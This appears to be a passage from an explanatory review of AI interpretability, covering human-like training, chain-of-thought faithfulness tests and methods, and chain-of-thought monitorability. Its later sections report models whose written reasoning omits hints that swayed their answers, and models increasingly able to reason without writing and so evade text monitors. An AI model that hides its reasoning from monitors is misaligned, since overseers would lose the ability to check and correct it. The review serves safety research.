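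A map like this could help researchers decide where to look. If a whole region responds to verbs, they can switch it off and see what the model can no longer do. But knowing where a model responds to verbs does not explain how it chooses one. Neuroscientists have had such maps of the brain for decades and still face the same difficulty.

### Whether people understand the models better

Very few researchers have directly tested whether human-like training makes a model easier for people to predict or explain, and none of these projects reports such a test among its main results. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* describes its experts as interpretable because the routing looks sensible and removing an expert has roughly the expected effect. *TopoLM* measures clustering and resemblance to the brain.

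Muttenthaler and colleagues come closest to testing whether people can predict these models. They showed people cases in which a retrained model and a comparison model disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with the retrained one. Their other results suggest that someone who always guessed that a model would choose what most people choose would be right about two thirds of the time on pictures from broadly different categories, compared with 36–57% before the retraining. A proper experiment would ask people to predict a model's choices and to say what change to a picture would alter them. The second question matters more for explanation, because a model can reach the human answer by relying on something people would never consider, such as the background.

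### Readability as models improve

Human-like training might be unnecessary if models became more readable as they approached human ability. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much of the early work on interpretability, has conjectured that they might, according to a 2019 post on his views by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In this account, very simple models are easy to read, and somewhat better ones are harder because they rely on muddled concepts that only partly fit the world. Models near human ability learn crisp concepts much like ours and become readable again. Models beyond human ability become harder to read because they learn better concepts that people do not have.

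If the conjecture is right, human-like inductive biases might help by keeping a capable model near the peak of interpretability. An early test found no sign of the conjectured rise towards that peak. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly and asked them which of two new pictures would activate it more. They collected over 120,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest seemed harder. Increasing the size of the model or dataset did not improve interpretability.

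In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human judges with an automatic score that closely matched their judgments, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. This is much broader evidence against the idea that interpretability simply rises with ability, but it does not refute Olah. Nobody knows where an image classifier belongs on a scale of general ability, so the decline could be either the first or the second fall in Olah's curve.

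When Cammarata (2026) retrained InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, with a newer architecture, its last layer became far easier to read. Readability may therefore depend on architectural details that are unrelated to ability. All of these tests also examined single units in vision models. A language model could have readable neurons at every level of ability but combine them in ways that become steadily harder to follow as ability increases.

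### Whether human reasoning is a good target

People are not very good at explaining themselves. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a similar failure. A model that copied human self-explanation perfectly would give reasons that sound right to us but are sometimes false.

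A system can resemble a person and still be hard to explain from the inside. Davies and Khakzar point out that cognitive scientists have long struggled to explain the brain, which is itself a black box. We predict one another fairly well because we share goals, habits and experiences, and we might be able to predict a human-like model in the same way. But such predictions can fail without warning where the model differs from us.

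Human reasoning about causes also contains errors that a designer might not want to copy. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared people and language models on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, they were told that high urbanisation causes high social mobility, and so does low interest in religion. The causal model has the shape

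$$C_1 \rightarrow E \leftarrow C_2$$

which researchers call a collider. Suppose each cause is present half the time, and the effect occurs whenever at least one of them is present. The right answers are then:

| What we know | Probability of $C_1$ |
|---|---|
| Only that $C_2$ is present | 1/2 |
| Only that the effect occurred | 2/3 |
| The effect occurred and $C_2$ is present | 1/2 |
| The effect occurred and $C_2$ is absent | 1 |

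In the first row, learning about one cause doesn't change how likely the other is. In the third, the second cause already accounts for the effect, so the first is less likely than it was in the second row, a pattern called explaining away.

The 48 people in an earlier experiment tended to think that one cause made the other more likely, even when they knew nothing about the effect. They also explained away too weakly. GPT-3.5 made the first mistake more strongly than people did, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly treated the causes as independent. But Claude's ratings moved the wrong way when the second cause already accounted for the effect, and no model got the whole pattern right.

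Dettki and colleagues then fitted a causal model with three adjustable numbers to each set of answers: how common the causes are, how strongly they act, and how likely the effect is without them. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the answers of both GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 with Claude's, 0.77 with people's and 0.50 with GPT-3.5's. This short causal model therefore described GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude better than it described people, so training them to answer more like people could have made it describe them less accurately.

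Part of the gap may come from the method, since people answered with a slider that started at 50, while the language models typed a number and ran on a setting that removes most randomness. The models are also several generations old. Because the study measured only answers, a good fit does not show that GPT-4o computes with these three numbers. Still, this is a clear case where making a model more human-like could make it harder to explain.

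### Concepts that people have no word for

A capable model may also find useful concepts that are unfamiliar to people. Forcing it to use only human concepts could then make it worse at its task, or lead it to encode the unfamiliar ones in variables with human names, as in leakage. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in a 2025 position paper that existing words are not enough for understanding AI, and that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts.

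They showed how one might add such a word to a language model by creating a new token and training only its vector until using the token in a request had the intended effect. One new word controlled the length of the answers and another made them more varied. Such words make it easier to give a model precise instructions. But people already understand length and variety, so the examples do not show that we can learn a concept that originated in the model.

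The best evidence for that comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that affected its moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another AI player could learn from examples. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind.

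This result is encouraging for those worried about alien concepts, because it shows that people can sometimes learn what a model knows, even when it goes beyond what people already know. But the study was very small, and it tested some of the best players in the world in a game where a computer can check every move. The grandmasters might have picked up a feel for the positions without being able to say what the positions had in common. The method also filtered out concepts that were hard to teach, so we can infer little from its success about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

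For a domain-general model, somebody would have to do this in every field where the model had surpassed its users. A doctor might be willing to learn one new concept that improved a diagnosis, but probably not the hundreds that a week of the model's answers could rely on.

### Cognitive Emulation

In *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed building general systems that reason as people do. Such a system would be good at chess, for example, for the same reasons people are. They aimed to reproduce the steps of human thought rather than simulate neurons, so that people could use what they already know about human abilities to predict what a system could and could not do.

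Leahy and Alfour use "magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding why, and a large language model is mostly magic. They did not expect to remove all of it, but planned to keep each opaque part small and put it inside a larger structure that people had designed and could follow, with known limits on what the whole system could do. The proposal concerns the structure of a complete system more than the inductive bias of one network.

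It stated aims and included no experiment. In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap that described its work as "cognitive software" and emphasized tools for writing, testing and combining AI components much as engineers do with ordinary programs. The roadmap kept the idea of small parts in an understandable structure, but it was again a plan and did not report a general system that matched current models while reasoning in human steps.

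Sutton's objection applies fully here, since a system confined to human ways of thinking gives up whatever a model could discover for itself. The proposal also leaves open whether the system's written steps explain its answers. If the parts are language models that pass written steps to one another, people can read every step, but the text explains the answer only if the models rely on it, which good engineering around the parts would not ensure.

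## Making written reasoning determine the answer

Large language models can write out their steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a concept library or a circuit, a chain of thought can describe almost any task, and a reader needs no special tools to follow it. But it explains an answer only if it helped produce that answer.

### Two causal diagrams

Let $Q$ be the question, $T$ the written text and $A$ the answer. Two simple causal models could connect them:

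$$Q \rightarrow T \rightarrow A \qquad\qquad T \leftarrow Q \rightarrow A$$

In the first diagram, the question affects the answer only through the text. In the second, the question produces both the text and the answer directly, so the two are correlated even though the text doesn't cause the answer. The model writes the text before the answer in both cases, so we can't use the order to tell which diagram is right. To find out, we have to change the text while keeping the question fixed. The answer should change with the text if the first diagram is right and stay the same if the second is.

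Real models usually mix the two. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured how much each route contributes. One of their questions asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and an altered version asks about Neptune. The reasoning for Vulcan points out that the two gods represent different elements, which suggests "no". The reasoning for Neptune says that both are gods of the sea, which suggests "yes". The researchers then gave models one question with the reasoning for the other. If $\text{Acc}(Q_i, T_j)$ is the share of answers that are right for the original question $Q_0$, the two effects are

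$$\text{indirect} = \text{Acc}(Q_0, T_0) - \text{Acc}(Q_0, T_1) \qquad \text{direct} = \text{Acc}(Q_0, T_0) - \text{Acc}(Q_1, T_0)$$

The indirect effect is large when the model's answer depends on the written reasoning, and the direct effect is large when the answer depends on the question itself. This test is an interchange intervention on words, so researchers don't have to find the part of the network that represents each reasoning step.

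| Model and task | Indirect effect, through the text (points) | Direct effect, from the question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, school mathematics | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT, questions that combine several facts | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4, questions that combine several facts | 40.0 | 22.2 |

When the researchers gave GPT-4 reasoning that led to a different answer, it changed its own answer only 30% of the time. This is partly because, in mathematics, GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as mistakes and worked out the right answer anyway, as a person might. A low indirect effect therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its written reasoning.

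### Cutting and editing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran simpler tests on a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all five, the other four probably made no difference.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning, and in one problem this clearly affected the answer. In that problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the false figure, reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

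The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or edited the text:

| Task | Accuracy without text (%) | Accuracy with text (%) | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
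| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer almost all the easy science questions without writing anything, and its written reasoning hardly affected its answers to them. On the logic questions, the written reasoning affected the answers without improving them.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model might use its written reasoning in ways readers could not see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against the exact phrasing carrying hidden information. These results are for one model from 2023. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did.

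That trend is hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that the corrected unfaithfulness score closely tracked the model's accuracy, and concluded that the score oversimplifies faithfulness. A better model may ignore cut or damaged written reasoning because it can solve the problem without it.

*LIFT* (2025), which proposes a training method based on interventions, uses a finer version of the cutting test that gives a score to each step. For an answer $a$ to question $q$ after steps $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the score of step $i$ is

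$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the whole text. If cutting the third step and everything after it lowers the probability to 0.3, the third step scores 1.10. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the step scores 0.02, and the model had practically reached its answer by the end of the second step.

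### Adding a hint to the question

Another kind of test changes the question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the change. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options of a multiple-choice question. Models changed their answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion or the new order.

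In 2025, Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Its researchers added six kinds of hint to exam questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed chain of thought is not necessarily more honest.

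Young repeated the test on 12 open models available by early 2026, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of texts that mentioned an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was that a user favoured some answer.

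A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final replies, so someone who reads only the replies will miss many of them. These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The hint test also measures something different from the editing tests. Suppose a hint towards option B leads a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B:

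$$\text{hint} \rightarrow T \rightarrow A$$

The text fails the hint test because it never mentions the hint, but it does cause the answer, so editing it would change the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Such a text explains how the model got from its argument to B, but not why it argued for B. For someone checking a decision for bias, the missing reason may matter more.

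### Letting a solver give the answer

The direct arrow from question to answer works like the side channel in a concept bottleneck. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) removes this arrow by having a language model translate the question into a short program with plain-English comments, which ordinary software then runs. If the question is how many cars are in a car park after two join the three already there, the model lists the smaller questions and writes a line of Python for each, and the Python interpreter outputs 5. The interpreter does not receive the original question, so its answer can depend only on the program.

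Lyu and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code that has since been withdrawn, and compared the method with an ordinary chain of thought:

| Task | Ordinary text (%) | Program and solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relations in short stories | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
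| Questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA) | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Much of the accuracy depended on the solver. When Codex had to predict the result of its own program instead of using the solver, accuracy in school mathematics fell by about 51 points.

The method stops helping on StrategyQA. Deciding whether a pear would sink in water, for example, requires knowing the two densities, which is harder than comparing them. The language model still supplies the facts, and it can get them wrong. In one case it correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but one of its steps stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. People judged the reasoning completely correct in only 66.7% of the correct StrategyQA answers they checked, though some of their objections were mistaken. Codex also often made syntax errors in the logic language the task required.

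The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step from program to answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation into a program is still opaque, so we can't tell from the program why the model chose it. In their main experiments, nothing forced the English comments to match the code, so the comments could mislead a reader who relied on them. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, makes its guarantee conditional on a correct translation. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) allows for translation errors by relaxing the strict logic where the solver cannot find a single answer, which presumably gives up part of the guarantee.

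For a domain-general model, a bigger obstacle is that much of what people ask has no obvious translation into a program. A program can add up a bill, but nobody knows how to write one that decides whether an apology sounds sincere.

### Training the answer to follow the text

Other methods keep the reasoning in ordinary language and try to make the answer depend more strongly on it. The simplest changes only how the model works through a question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models split questions into smaller ones and answer those first. Models that did this changed their final answers much more often when the researchers corrupted the reasoning.

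Paul and colleagues trained for the same property with a method called FRODO. One small model writes the steps, and another reads the question and the steps and gives the answer. The first learns to prefer correct steps to misleading or irrelevant ones. For the second, let $r_w$ be correct steps that lead to the right answer $y_w$, and $r_l$ misleading steps that lead to a wrong answer $y_l$. Two of its three losses are

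$$-\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l)$$

where $x$ is the question. The second loss rewards a wrong answer if the steps support it, so the model cannot succeed by going straight from the question to the answer. Interchange intervention training works in much the same way, with activations in place of sentences. The third loss makes the right answer score higher with the correct steps than with the misleading ones.

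With a three-billion-parameter base model, FRODO raised the indirect effect on StrategyQA to 39.9 points, from 32.2 with ordinary training on written reasoning. On a second task it rose only from 29.2 to 31.2. Accuracy improved by about 4 to 17 points across four tasks, so strengthening the link between the reasoning and the answer did not make the model less capable here.

FRODO needs a larger model to write the misleading steps, and preference training adds another stage. A model that follows its written steps more closely will also follow mistakes in them more closely, whereas GPT-4 often got school mathematics right because it did not follow bad steps. Paul and colleagues tested FRODO only on models with up to seven billion parameters, and they acknowledge that their measure does not examine a model's internal reasoning.

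### When a model has to write

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in succession. It can take more steps by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from there. It may not need to do this for an easy question, but it cannot answer a hard enough one any other way, so the intermediate results have to appear in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives this as the reason that hard tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

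This matters for monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out some causes of an answer and still contain a plain warning that something is wrong. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods. They also warned that the opportunity to do so was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

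One danger is that developers will reward reasoning for appearing sensible or harmless. This changes the text directly but need not change how the model behaves, so the text may look better and reveal less. Rewarding short texts can do similar damage, because a text can be long enough for the model to reach the answer but too short for a reader to follow. Developers could also adopt latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as lists of numbers instead of words. Those results might still determine the answer, but people would need the tools described in earlier sections to read them.

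A model may also become able to reason without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing when their base models predict text better, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and reasoning without writing, and cites reports that GPT-6 Astra has a looped architecture. A looped model runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps before it writes a word.

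Measurements from late 2026 fit this account. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) records that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

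These results mean that for a growing range of questions, the model could have reached its answer without the reasoning text, so the difficulty of the question is no longer good evidence that the text was needed. They do not show that current models' reasoning texts are false.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to protect the link by rewarding texts that carry information about the output. For each question $x$, a model writes $n$ texts $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output. Apart from a correction for length, the reward for text $z_i$ with output $o_i$ is

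$$\log \frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_1) + \dots + p(o_i \mid x, z_n)}{n}$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own text and 0.2 after each of three other texts. Its average probability is 0.35, and the reward is about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero because the text would have made no difference. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given text, so that words keep their usual meanings. This method doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what a good text looks like.

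In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to write shorter reasoning. A language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, and on hard science questions the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training then recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the model had not trained on, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

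Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points when added. For the original GPT-OSS-120B, only 41.9% of the texts on the science questions contained a passage that clearly did so. That is low for questions written to challenge experts, although many small effects could add up without any one passage passing this threshold. After training with the looser of two limits on how far the model could change, the figure was 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the average text had grown from 71 sentences to 115.

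On three safety benchmarks, the training made it easier to predict from a partial text whether the final response would be safe, and the texts became slightly shorter. The better predictability helps a monitor, but when Anwar and colleagues cut the texts short to measure their influence on the response, they found no increase. They do not yet know whether the gains would survive further training, or how well they would hold up as models become able to do more without writing.
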